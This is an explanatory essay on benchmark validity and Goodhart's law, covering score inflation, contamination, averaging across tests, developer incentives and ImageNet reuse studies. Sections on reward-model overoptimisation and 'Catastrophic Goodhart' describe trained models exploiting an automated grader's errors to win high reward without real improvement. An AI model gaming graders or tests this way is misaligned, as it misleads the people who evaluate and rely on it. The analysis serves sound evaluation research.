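# Do AI benchmarks still measure progress? Many imperfect tests and Goodhart's law

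## What benchmark scores are asked to show

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare AI models. Developers usually publish benchmark scores when they announce a new model, and readers take a higher score as a sign of greater capability across a whole kind of task, including tasks that are not in the test. Researchers now dispute that inference because many benchmarks have leaked into training data, some contain faulty questions, and developers train models with the tests in mind. Whether rising scores still show rising capability depends partly on what people want to learn from a score, which varies widely.

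### From items to a ranking

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) divides a benchmark into four components: a problem to solve, a dataset with separate parts for training and evaluation, a metric, and a public leaderboard that ranks models by score. MNIST, a benchmark from 1998, has all four. The problem is to name the digit in a small greyscale image of handwriting. Each evaluation image is an item, or test question, labelled with the correct digit. A model's score is the share of items it gets right. The best methods now score about 99.87%, which means they misread about 13 images in every 10,000.

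In symbols, for a model f and n items with inputs xᵢ and correct answers yᵢ, the measured error is

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where ℓ is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Nobody cares about those particular images, however. The quantity of interest is the expected error, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], the average over all the images of that kind that the model could ever meet. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions under which the first number is a fair estimate of the second: the items are independent of the model (so nobody trained the model on them), they are independent draws from a single distribution, and there are enough of them.

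Tests for language models follow the same pattern with different items. MMLU, for years the best known, has 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions. When a model writes its own answer, the score depends more on the scoring rule. *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes a benchmark on which the right answer was "$5" and the grading software marked "5 dollars" and "$5.00" as wrong.

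The format goes back to the late 1980s, when DARPA, the US defence research agency, wanted to know whether the AI research it funded was making progress. The agency had funded the field through years of large promises. In 1966, for instance, a group of students got one summer to build "a significant portion of a visual system". To measure progress, DARPA had researchers compete on narrow problems such as speech recognition, with shared training data and evaluation data that they had not seen. On its first speech test, in 1987, the most advanced AI of the day failed to beat simple statistical methods, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). Scores on a test like this showed only which system transcribed speech better.

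### How many benchmarks there are

The figure of "tens of thousands" comes from the same Stanford HAI article, which mentions it in passing and gives no count or method. The nearest thing to a count is lower. Papers with Code, a website that tracked results across machine learning, had 9,327 benchmark leaderboards and 5,628 datasets when Meta closed it in July 2025, according to Codesota's *Papers with Code* (2026). Codesota presents itself as the site's successor, so it is not a neutral source, and no such site lists everything. The supply of benchmarks is growing, and NeurIPS (2025), one of the main machine-learning conferences, reports consistent growth in the datasets and benchmarks track it opened in 2021.

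Very few of these tests are used in public comparisons between leading models. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) examined the announcements of 139 model releases by eleven major developers in 2025 and found 231 benchmarks. Of these, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, so readers cannot use them to compare companies, and 38.5% appeared in a single release. Only a few were widely used, among them GPQA Diamond (hard science questions), LiveCodeBench (programming problems) and AIME 2025 (competition mathematics). Developers also labelled the same benchmark differently in different announcements, sometimes within one company. Baack and colleagues conclude that the highlighted scores serve less to measure models than to tell a story of progress. This is a harsh reading, and it applies only to advertising, since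 they left out technical documentation and research papers and assume that companies run many more tests than they announce.

### Goodhart's law

The standard worry about benchmark scores is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to lose its value once it becomes a target. The economist Charles Goodhart was describing central banks, which in the early 1970s began to set policy by whichever measure of the money supply had tracked incomes most steadily. By 1975 those relationships had broken down, worst of all for the measures the banks had picked. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. In a recollection that a blog on central banking reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" with only limited observation behind it. Hoskin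 (1996), in *The 'awful idea of accountability'*, generalised it to every measure that becomes a target. Strathern (1997), in *'Improving ratings'*, an anthropologist's comment on the auditing of British universities, supplied the wording that people now quote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The psychologist Donald Campbell had a parallel law for social statistics, in versions that go back to 1969. He held that the more weight an indicator carries in public decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the process it should monitor.

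Baack and colleagues apply a strong form of Goodhart's law to benchmarks, in which a metric stops being informative once developers optimise for it. But Goodhart described a tendency, and neither his wording nor Strathern's specifies how much optimisation pressure makes a metric fail or in what way it fails. The way it fails matters for benchmarks because a set of scores carries several kinds of information, and one kind can become unreliable while the others remain reliable.

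### Level, order and construct validity

The level is the score itself, say 80% of items correct. The order is the ranking of models by score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that model A scores 80% on an old test and model B scores 70%, and that on fresh items of the same kind they score 68% and 59%. The old scores were well above the fresh ones, but they still ranked the better model first. If the fresh scores had been 61% and 66%, the old ranking would have been wrong too. Inflated scores have little effect on the order as long as the inflation is about the same for every model.

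Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures the ability that people say it measures. A test can lack it even when level and order both look sound, since new items of the same kind may share the defect of the old ones. If models can pick the right answer to a reading question from cues in its wording, a thousand new questions with the same cues will confirm the scores and the ranking, even though both have little to do with reading. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat validity as a property of the interpretation rather than of the test. On their account, a measured performance supports an inference only when combined with assumptions, and stronger claims need more of them. "Model A named more of these digits correctly" needs almost none. "Model A reads handwriting better" needs the MNIST images to be a fair sample of handwriting, and "computers can now see" needs many more assumptions.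 They recommend stating the inference, listing the assumptions, collecting evidence for and against each, and then limiting the claim to what the evidence supports.

Several common benchmark defects affect these properties differently. Contamination is the presence of test items, or close equivalents, in a model's training data. A contaminated model can recall an answer instead of working it out. This raises the level of its score, and also distorts the order of models if some saw more of the test than others. Most popular benchmarks are vulnerable to this because they are static, with a fixed set of published items. The traditional safeguard is a held-out test, whose items are kept from developers and out of training data. Secrecy guards against leaks but does not improve construct validity, because the test may still measure the wrong ability.

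A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so close together, usually near the maximum, that it no longer separates them. MNIST is an example. The scores may still be accurate, but they no longer rank the models reliably, because a gap of a few hundredths of a point can depend on a handful of ambiguous items.

### Three positions

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that no finite test can stand for general ability, even if its questions never leak and nobody games it. Their title comes from a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. He finds a room for carrots, a room for things that hang on walls, and finally a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

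Raji and colleagues' two main cases are ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a suite of English-language tasks whose makers presented it as a test of general language understanding. GLUE's makers collected 30 proposals in an informal survey of colleagues and filtered them largely on practical grounds such as licensing and format. The eight or nine tasks that remained all ask for a judgement on one sentence or a pair of sentences. ImageNet's contents are similarly arbitrary. In its 2011 version, 45% of the images came from the United States and about 1% each from China and India. A high score shows that a model does well on the collection. Raji and colleagues do not think it can show that a model understands language, or that a larger collection would change this. Companies have drawn such broad conclusions anyway. In January 2021, Microsoft called a better-than-human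 result on SuperGLUE, GLUE's successor, an important milestone toward general AI.

The examples are dated, since current models handle a far wider range of tasks than GLUE contained, but the complaint is less so. From the benchmarks that developers highlighted in 2025, Baack and colleagues examined five popular ones in a category they call "general knowledge application". They found that the makers of these benchmarks claim to measure knowledge or reasoning in general but mostly test science and engineering subjects, especially mathematics. Raji and colleagues would keep benchmarks but tie each one to a concrete, well-scoped task. For broader questions they prefer other methods, such as error analysis, audits and ablation (removing parts of a system to see what each contributes).

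In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt goes through the criticisms of benchmarks, from gaming to poor transfer to the real world, and comments, "All of this is true." Under statistical theory, researchers should have kept test data hidden, but they put it on the internet and competed over the same items for years. "They shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did," Hardt writes of benchmarks. He argues that their value lies in ranking models, because rankings carry over from one dataset to another to a surprising degree, while accuracies do not, even between similar datasets. He therefore calls rankings "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks".

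This somewhat weakens Raji and colleagues' argument. If the ranking of models on an odd assortment of dog breeds and beaches predicts their ranking on quite different image collections, the assortment measures something broader than performance on its own images. But a ranking can't show how much broader, because models can keep the same order on twenty image datasets and all be poor at seeing.

Hardt does not think the old stability carries over to language models. Developers train them on text scraped from the web, so nobody comparing them knows how much practice each has had at the tested task, and a worse model may score higher because it has had more. Language models also take many tests at once, and the results have to be merged into a single ranking. Hardt likens this to an election, and as in elections, adding a weak contender can change the order of the leaders. As models become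 better than the people who used to grade them, other models do the grading, and they are biased in their own favour. Hardt thinks the field managed without a theory of benchmarks "mostly by sheer luck".

Sanmi Koyejo, a computer scientist at Stanford, suspects that the two camps are talking about different uses of the same number. Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* distinguishes benchmarks that guide development from those that certify readiness. A team checking whether its new version beats the old one can use a rough signal, and a wrong reading wastes a training run. Someone deciding whether a system is safe to allow needs the score's absolute level to be meaningful, and if the test is misleading, the people harmed usually had no part in the measurement. Regulators have the hardest task. A company with doubts about a score can run a pilot first, while a regulator often cannot, and it faces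 developers who optimise against whatever threshold the rule sets. Interviews with practitioners by Hardy and colleagues in 2025, which Koyejo cites, fit the distinction. Everyone used benchmarks to compare models, but people in product and policy work often judged them inadequate for substantive decisions.

Koyejo therefore asks which property of a benchmark survives, the order, the level or the construct, rather than whether the benchmark is valid. He does not assume that the order always survives. Saturation alone can destroy it. A 2026 study by Akhtar and colleagues, which his essay cites, found that close to half of widely used benchmarks no longer separate the leading models.

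He classes Raji and colleagues as critics of the certificate, which fits only part of their paper. They also object to where benchmarks have led the field. They recall that in the 1960s chess drew AI researchers into deep tree search, which won games, while other problems were neglected. Koyejo describes a similar worry as a magnetised compass that sends a whole field up the wrong hill. His distinction therefore doesn't settle the disagreement over whether, after years of optimisation, the ranking of models on a finite set of tests still reflects the abilities that people care about. Hardt's best evidence that it once did comes from image classification in the 2010s, when researchers could still choose what data a model trained on before they tested it.

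## How optimisation separates a score from capability, and what many tests change

Goodhart's law covers several mechanisms. One is luck, which statisticians can correct for. Others begin only when scores get very high or when people start to act on them. The theory only partly supports what people who rely on benchmarks often hope, that using many tests protects them because the tests are unlikely to all mislead in the same way.

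### Four variants

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) divide Goodhart effects into four kinds. They imagine a regulator who cares about a goal G but can observe only a proxy M, and who accepts every option whose M exceeds a threshold. For benchmarks, G is capability, M is the score, and the regulator is anyone who acts on scores, such as a customer choosing a model. The benchmark examples below are hypothetical.

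*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. In the simplest model, M equals G plus a normally distributed error, so a very high M usually reflects both a high G and a lucky error. Say a hospital tests 40 models on 300 medical questions and buys the top scorer. That model is probably good, but it probably also got lucky with the questions, and it will do somewhat worse on the next 300. A developer who publishes only the best of several results inflates the score in the same way. Manheim and Garrabrant think no inexact metric can avoid this. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest form of Goodhart to beat and advises "just use Bayes!", which means marking down a high score by as much as luck usually contributes.

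*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection reaches a range where the old relationship between M and G no longer holds. Say a test of school arithmetic has 1,000 questions and its answer key is wrong on 20 of them. Up to 98%, a higher score goes with better arithmetic. But a model that never makes a mistake scores exactly 98%, so a model that scores 99.5% must have matched at least 15 of the key's wrong answers, most likely because it had seen the key. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a change in regime, and compare it to a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limit. In a second form, the regulator assumed too simple a relationship from the start. For example, a company might notice that, among models scoring between 20% and 50% on a coding test, each extra ten points saved its programmers an hour a week, and then assume the same gain at 90%. *Embedded Agency* describes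 extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate than the regressional kind because the break comes suddenly.

In both of these variants the regulator only selects, whereas in *causal* Goodhart it intervenes. Suppose models trained on more chemistry text score higher on a multiple-choice chemistry test and are also more useful to chemists. A developer notices the correlation and trains its next model on multiple-choice questions from other subjects. The model gets better at eliminating wrong options, so its score rises, but chemists find it no more useful than before. Manheim and Garrabrant give a school example, in which a teacher coaches pupils in test-taking and their scores on two tests become less correlated. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes the same problem for automated graders. If informative answers tend to be long, a grader may learn to reward length,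 and a model trained against it writes longer answers that are no better. In the crudest form, somebody sets the metric directly, as when a teacher alters grades, and training on leaked test items comes close to this.

*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second party with goals of its own. Say a company sells a cheap model and an expensive one that do the same work equally well. It wants customers to buy the expensive one, so it trains only that model for the format of a popular test, and customers who choose by score buy it. Manheim and Garrabrant connect this form with Campbell's law and distinguish it from "cobra effects", where the regulator creates the problem by paying for the metric. The name comes from a story, possibly a legend, that the British in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began to breed them.

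Manheim and Garrabrant work this out for a single metric and add in a footnote that using several "follows similar dynamics". Whether it does depends on what the tests' errors have in common.

### Averaging many tests

An illustration with invented numbers shows how this works for pure selection. Let a model's score on test i be

Sᵢ = C + E + eᵢ.

Here C is the model's capability, with variance 1 across models; E is an error shared by all its test scores, with variance t; and each eᵢ is an independent error specific to test i, with variance v. All of these are uncorrelated and normal with mean zero, so the average score is zero.

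Averaging over n tests leaves C and E as they were and shrinks the variance of the independent part to v/n. The average score therefore has variance 1 + t + v/n. For normal quantities there is a simple rule for estimating one from another, which Thomas and Kwa use in *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. The expected value of the goal is the score multiplied by their covariance and divided by the variance of the score. The covariance of C with the average score is 1, so for a model with average score s,

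expected capability = s / (1 + t + v/n).

The table uses t = 0.25 and v = 4, so a single test is mostly noise and the shared error is small. It gives the factor by which to multiply a score, and the chance that, of two models picked at random, the one with the higher average is more capable.

| Tests in the average | Factor | Higher scorer is more capable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 64% |
| 10 | 0.61 | 78% |
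| 100 | 0.78 | 84% |
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 85% |
| Unlimited | 0.80 | 85% |

A model that scores 2 on one test has an expected capability of only 0.38. If it averages 2 over a hundred tests, the estimate is 1.55. Adding more tests after that barely raises the estimate. Averaging reduces independent error but not shared error, so the factor that multiplies the score can never exceed 1/(1 + t), or 0.80.

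"Error" here means distortion in scores that differs between models, so inflation that is equal for all of them does not count. Shared error arises when some models score higher than their capability warrants across many tests, which could happen if their developer trained them on far more exam-style questions than its rivals did.

Collecting more scores of the same kind does not even reveal how large the shared error is. C and E enter every test together, as a sum, so a world with much capability and little shared error can produce the same scores as one with less capability and more shared error. The correction that *Embedded Agency* recommends needs a value for t, and that has to come from outside the set of tests, for instance from a different kind of test or from real work. (Indices such as the Epoch Capabilities Index use a statistical model in place of a plain average, but the model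 still needs some assumption about this.)

The illustration also assumes that error has nothing to do with capability. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption for normal variables. If capability has variance a, the total error has variance b, and their covariance is c, the factor at high scores becomes

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

With unlimited tests, a is 1 and b is 0.25, so the factor is 0.80 when c is 0. If the developers of the best models also train hardest for tests, c is positive, and a value of 0.2 lowers the factor to 0.73. If weaker developers train hardest, with c at −0.2, the factor rises to 0.94 and high scores are more trustworthy than when c is 0. Majka and El-Mhamdi leave averages of several proxies to future work, but hope that combining metrics will help through "natural variance reduction". Averaging does reduce the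 independent part of the error.

### Where developers put their effort

Developers build their models knowing which tests people look at, whereas the discussion so far took the models as given and considered only how to choose among them. The standard economic model for such cases comes from *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), which devised it for employment contracts. An employer wants a worker to do several tasks but can measure only some of them, and those with noise. The worker divides effort among the tasks, and pay depends on what the employer measures. The paper's running example is the dispute over paying American teachers by their pupils' test results. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test. In 1989, a teacher in South Carolina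 had been caught passing the answers to her class.

The central step is short. A worker who can move effort freely between tasks will put it where one more unit pays most, and will keep several tasks going only if their returns are equal at the margin. If teaching basic skills earns a bonus and teaching higher-order thinking earns nothing, effort moves to basic skills. Holmstrom and Milgrom then ask how large the bonus should be. Let B₁ be the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task and B₂ the value of a little more on the unmeasured one. Let k be the amount of unmeasured work that the worker drops for each extra unit of measured work. The best bonus rate is proportional to

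B₁ − kB₂,

and it shrinks further if the measure is noisy and the worker dislikes risk. When kB₂ is larger than B₁, the bonus does more harm than good, however accurate the measure is. In one version, about a building contractor whose punctuality the client can measure and whose care the client can't, a fixed fee with no bonus at all is best. This depends on an assumption that earlier models usually left out, namely that people do a fair amount of work without any bonus.

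A second example, again with invented numbers, applies the idea to benchmarks. A developer wants to raise its average score over 1,000 equally weighted tests. One unit of effort on capability adds 1 point to every test, and therefore to the average. One unit of effort on a trick, such as a way of guessing well on multiple-choice questions, adds 10 points to each test where it works and nothing to the rest. If the trick works on k tests, the average rises by 10k/1,000 points. It therefore has to work on more than 100 tests to raise the average more than the same effort on capability would.

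The better argument for having many tests is that they make most tricks less effective than honest work. If a unit of effort adds 1 point to every test when spent on honest work, but 10 points to each test a trick works on, the trick wins when that is the only test. Across a thousand varied tests, most tricks work on too few to raise the average as much as honest work does. This protection depends on variety. If all 1,000 tests are multiple choice and the trick exploits that format, a unit of effort still adds 10 points to the average. The trick beats honest work whenever it works on tests carrying more than a tenth of the total weight, whether there are ten tests or a thousand. A developer that advertises results on only a dozen tests has an incentive to raise the average of those twelve, whatever else it runs in private.

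The threshold depends on how many points the trick and the capability work each add per test. If the test makers keep their items secret and the trick then adds only 2 points per test, it has to fit more than 500 tests. The threshold falls when models already answer nearly everything that can be answered. If a unit of work on capability then adds only 0.2 points per test, a trick that still adds 10 raises the total score more than that work does once it fits more than 20 tests. Developers should therefore find tricks most tempting on tests that are close to saturation.

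Effort also changes the selection problem. Averaging removes the independent error from tricks that each fit one test, but not the shared error from tricks that fit them all. Developers under pressure to raise an average will look for tricks that work on as many tests as possible. As they get better at this, the variance of the shared error in the first illustration grows, provided some developers use such tricks more than others. If it rose from 0.25 to 1, the ceiling on the factor would fall from 0.80 to 0.50.

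The arithmetic leaves out several factors. Tricks run out, because a model that has learned the multiple-choice format gains nothing from learning it again, and early effort on either tricks or capability brings more than later effort. Developers also earn money from customers who use the models, which gives them a reason beyond test scores to build capability. The more they depend on these customers, the more tests a trick must work on before it is worth the effort.

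Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy is not easy to apply to benchmarks either. An employer who distrusts a measure can stop paying for it, but customers, investors and journalists all reward benchmark scores, and no single party controls how much. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) brings the model closer to AI by adding a benchmark designer, who chooses how much each item counts, and a laboratory, which divides its effort among activities such as pretraining and fine-tuning. The designer picks the weights that maximise the social value of the resulting improvements, minus the laboratory's costs and the risk it bears from noisy results. This is a sensible way to design one index, but it assumes that laboratories respond to that index, when they can advertise a different one.

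Holmstrom and Milgrom's second remedy is to restrict the competing activity when the employer can't measure the desired one. For benchmarks, this would mean banning training on test material, or using secret test items to make such training harder. Either measure makes training on the test less rewarding without changing the reward for improving the model's capabilities.

### When the error has a heavy tail

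In the first illustration every error was normal, and the factor was the same for a score of 2 as for a score of 20. Selecting for higher scores always picked out more capable models, though capability rose by less than the scores did. This depends on how quickly a normal distribution thins out. Of the values at least 4 standard deviations above the mean, fewer than one in a hundred are at least 5 above it. An extreme score is therefore most likely to come partly from capability and partly from error, because getting all of it from either one would require a much rarer value.

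A random variable X is heavy-tailed if P(X > x) falls more slowly than any exponential, meaning that e^(λx) · P(X > x) grows without limit for every positive λ. When heavy-tailed terms are added together, an extreme total usually comes from one very large term. If error has a heavier tail than capability, that term is nearly always the error.

A simpler invented example behaves much the same way. Suppose 1,000 models take a test and 990 of the scores match capability exactly. The other ten models are, on average, as capable as the rest, but they got hold of the answers and have the ten highest scores. If capability is measured in standard deviations from the average model, the top 500 models by score average about 0.8, the top 50 about 1.7, the top 20 about 1.3 and the top 10 zero. Moderate selection by score therefore works well, but selecting only the top 10 is no better than choosing models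 at random.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), which grew out of Thomas and Kwa's post, proves general versions of both outcomes. It considers only candidates whose capability plus error exceeds a threshold, as that threshold rises without limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies the same set-up for particular distributions and also tracks the correlation between score and goal among the remaining candidates. The table gives the main results, with "capability" meaning whatever goal the selector has.

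| Source | Capability | Error | Expected capability as selection hardens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | No upper bound | Independent, tail lighter than exponential | Rises without limit |
| Kwa and colleagues | Much lighter tail than the error | Independent, heavy tail | Returns to the average of all candidates |
| El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Uniform between 0 and 1 | Independent, exponential | Rises, then stays level |
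| El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Uniform between 0 and 1 | Independent, power law | Rises, then returns to the average |
| El-Mhamdi and Hoang | No lower bound | Thickest tail for the worst candidates | Falls without limit |
| Majka and El-Mhamdi | Exponential | Heavy tail, larger when capability is low | Falls to its minimum |

"Catastrophic" in Kwa and colleagues' title means that the selected candidates are no better than a random draw. One reader of the original post objected that this isn't very bad, since everybody started there. Thomas and Kwa replied that they had in mind "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model completely loses one skill while learning another. As long as error is independent of capability, selection does no worse on average than a random draw. It can do worse in the last two rows of the table because error there is largest for bad candidates, so an extreme score is evidence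 of a bad one.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rough rule for how selective one can safely be when the error is thick-tailed and the goal is bounded. Selection can become harmful when the selected fraction is about as small as the ratio of the error's standard deviation to the goal's. By this rule, if the correlation between score and goal is 0.9, taking less than the top 49% may already be unsafe. Picking the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. These figures are not general limits. In one of their examples where the goal also had a thick tail, the harm appeared only at a selection of about one in four million. Still, people mostly use leaderboards to find out which model is first, which is about the most selective way to use scores.

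### Where benchmarks break the assumptions

Benchmark scores usually run from 0 to 100%, and a bounded quantity can't have a heavy tail in the strict sense. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents their catastrophe. But the theorem that makes capability rise without limit needs a threshold that can also rise without limit, and a benchmark's threshold can't exceed 100%. The cap on the score hides high capability as well as large errors. In the example with the leaked answers, no score exceeded 100%, yet choosing the top ten was useless. For benchmarks, the shape of the error over the range that scores cover matters more than its behaviour at infinity.

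The weakest assumption is that error is independent of capability. Kwa and colleagues concede that real cases seem to violate it. A reviewer of the original post called it implausible, because people usually worry about extremal Goodhart, in which a proxy works in familiar conditions and fails in new ones, so its error depends on the conditions. Without independence, light-tailed error doesn't ensure that harder selection keeps raising capability. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which capability is normal with variance 1, and the error is normal with variance 4 for middling candidates, those within one standard deviation of the average, and zero for everyone else. Although scores are exact for the best candidates, a total above 6 is over a million times likelier to come from a middling candidate with a huge error than from an exceptional one. Kwa and colleagues say expected capability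 approaches 0 as the score threshold rises. It should approach 1, because the top of the middling range supplies nearly all the extreme scores, but in either case harder selection stops helping. A benchmark would have this pattern if middling developers gamed it and the best ones did not.

The tail is also no longer a reliable guide under dependence. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's heavy-tailed case, a *lighter* tail makes the goal collapse faster, the opposite of what the independent results suggest. They worked through only two forms of dependence, so this may not hold in general.

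All these results treat optimisation as a choice among existing candidates, but developers train models towards a target. Kwa and colleagues study a common kind of training that rewards a model for answers an automated grader scores highly and penalises it for drifting from its starting version. If the grader's errors have a heavy tail, there are versions of the model with an arbitrarily high average reward, almost no drift and no real improvement. Such a version behaves normally nearly all the time but very rarely gives an answer that the grader enormously overrates. The proof does not require the grader's errors to be independent of true quality, but it shows only that these versions exist, and training may never produce them. The result has little bearing on an ordinary benchmark, where each item is worth at most one point, so one overrated answer can barely raise an average over thousands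 of items.

Kwa and colleagues examined graders of this sort to see whether real errors have heavy tails. One grader's scores for 16,000 texts written by a chat model were roughly normally distributed, which suggests light-tailed error. Yet *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* had found that quality fell under hard optimisation against similar graders. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depended on quality, though they also allow that the two sets of graders differed.

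*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) is more pessimistic about general-purpose AI. It argues that a proxy leaves many aspects of what people want unconstrained and that the error can grow along any of them, so developers cannot know the shape of the error's tail in advance. The paper therefore treats harm from continued optimisation as a plausible default and calls for a limit on optimisation pressure. But it is a large step from not knowing the tail's shape to concluding that optimisation is probably harmful. For a benchmark, researchers can also estimate the error by writing new questions using the original method, giving them to the same models, and checking how far the scores fall and whether the models' ranking changes.

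## ImageNet: a public test reused for a decade

Researchers have checked an old benchmark against new items most thoroughly in image recognition. For most of the 2010s they compared models on the same 50,000 ImageNet photographs, each showing something from one of 1,000 classes, such as "Irish terrier". They published hundreds of results on these images and probably ran thousands more trials in private. According to statistical theory, so much reuse could make the scores worthless. When a team at Berkeley collected new photographs in 2019, every model did worse on them, but the models' ranking hardly changed.

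### Why reuse should have ruined the test

A test set gives a fair estimate of a model's accuracy as long as nobody used it to design the model. In practice, researchers look at the score, change the model and test again, so the next model depends partly on the test items. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) says that a test set used this way "can never be a true test set again in the strictest sense". Such reuse can cause adaptive overfitting, in which a model's score rises above its accuracy on new items from the same source because its developers responded to earlier scores.

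Testing many models on the same test set does little by itself to make the scores less accurate. If researchers fix k models in advance and run them all on n items, the largest gap between score and true accuracy is of order √(log k / n), which barely grows with k. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) use this reasoning in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* to calculate that, with 50,000 images, researchers could test more than 257,000 models of typical accuracy and still have a 95% chance that every score is within one percentage point of the true accuracy. But if each model can depend on the scores of earlier ones, the worst-case gap grows to order √(k/n).

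In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) demonstrate this with an attack that requires no skill at the task. Suppose a competition has 4,000 hidden yes-or-no answers, and a contestant submits 1,000 random lists of answers. All score close to 50%, but about half score slightly above 50% by luck. The contestant keeps those lists and takes their majority answer for each item. Each kept list beats chance by only about 0.6 points on average, but combining them adds up these small advantages. The combined list scores about 61%, though it would still score 50% on new items.

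Milder versions occur in real contests. Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, ran a contest on Higgs boson data in which one team adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its score on the public leaderboard. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) reports that the team led that leaderboard but came eighth in the final ranking, which used data the organisers had held back.

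Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. The contestant with the random lists would learn very little, because few of the lists would set a new best. With a margin of one point, the published score can improve at most about 100 times, however many submissions there are. Blum and Hardt prove that, for k submissions and a test set of n examples, the error in the best published score under the Ladder stays within the order of (log k / n)^(1/3).

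The table gives the values of the three formulas for 50,000 items, in percentage points. The formulas omit constant factors, which are set to 1 here, so the table shows how fast the worst-case error grows rather than how much error to expect.

| Submissions | Models fixed in advance | Ladder | Ordinary leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.2 | 5.2 | 14 |
| 5,000 | 1.3 | 5.5 | 32 |
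| 50,000 | 1.5 | 6.0 | 100 |

The Ladder needs a fairly large test, because *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes a weakness in it that leads to severe overfitting when there are few items. ImageNet had plenty of items but didn't use the Ladder, and researchers saw their exact scores every time.

### New photographs

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They took candidate photographs uploaded in a similar period to Flickr, the photo-sharing site ImageNet's makers had used. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw 48 images at a time and picked those that showed a given class. At least ten workers judged each image. Each set of 48 included some original ImageNet photographs, so the team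 could choose new images that workers picked about as often as the old ones. The finished test had 10,000 images.

The team did the same for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of much smaller images in ten classes. Two team members labelled the candidate images themselves, and the new test had 2,000 images.

On the new ImageNet photographs, accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 points. Here are five of the 66 models, with their ranks among all of them:

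| Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet large | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet-A large | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

A straight line fits the results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points.

By this formula, a model that scores 70% on the old images scores 57.5% on the new ones, and a model that scores 80% scores 68.6%. A gain of ten points on the old test corresponds to a gain of about eleven on the new one. On CIFAR-10 the slope was 1.69, and accuracy fell by anywhere from 3 points for the best models to 15 for the worst.

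The slope is the main evidence against adaptive overfitting. Developers of later models had more earlier scores to learn from. If they had merely fitted their models to the old photographs, much of their gain would have vanished on new ones, and the slope would have been below 1. Recht and colleagues concede that reuse might have inflated every score by about the same amount, which would leave the slope unchanged.

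Chance can't explain the fall either, since it accounts for only about one point in a test of 10,000 images. Recht and colleagues mainly suspect the choice of images. They assembled two more test sets from the same pool of candidates, using images that workers had picked more often, and removed wrongly labelled images by hand from all three sets.

| Average share of workers who picked the image | Average change in accuracy |
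|---|---|
| 73% (the main new test) | −11.8 points |
| 85% | −3.2 points |
| 93% | +2.1 points |

Accuracy therefore changed by about 14 points depending on a detail of image selection that few readers would think to ask about. An ImageNet score of 80% was never a good estimate of how often a model recognises objects in photographs generally.

Recht and colleagues also offer a simple model of how the order can survive such a change. Give each model a single skill s, and let the difficulty of the images follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². If a model's chance of getting an image right is Φ(s − difficulty), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, its accuracy over the whole test is

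Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

Harder images raise μ and lower every model's accuracy, but the more skilled model still scores higher. The paper presents this as an illustration, not as the true explanation. It assumes that one number describes each model, which excludes the possibility that a model is especially well prepared for one set of images.

### Kaggle and ImageNot

Kaggle competitions allow a cleaner test of reuse because their reused and new test items differ only by chance. Kaggle usually splits each test set at random into a public part, whose scores contestants see during the competition, and a private part, which decides the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each.

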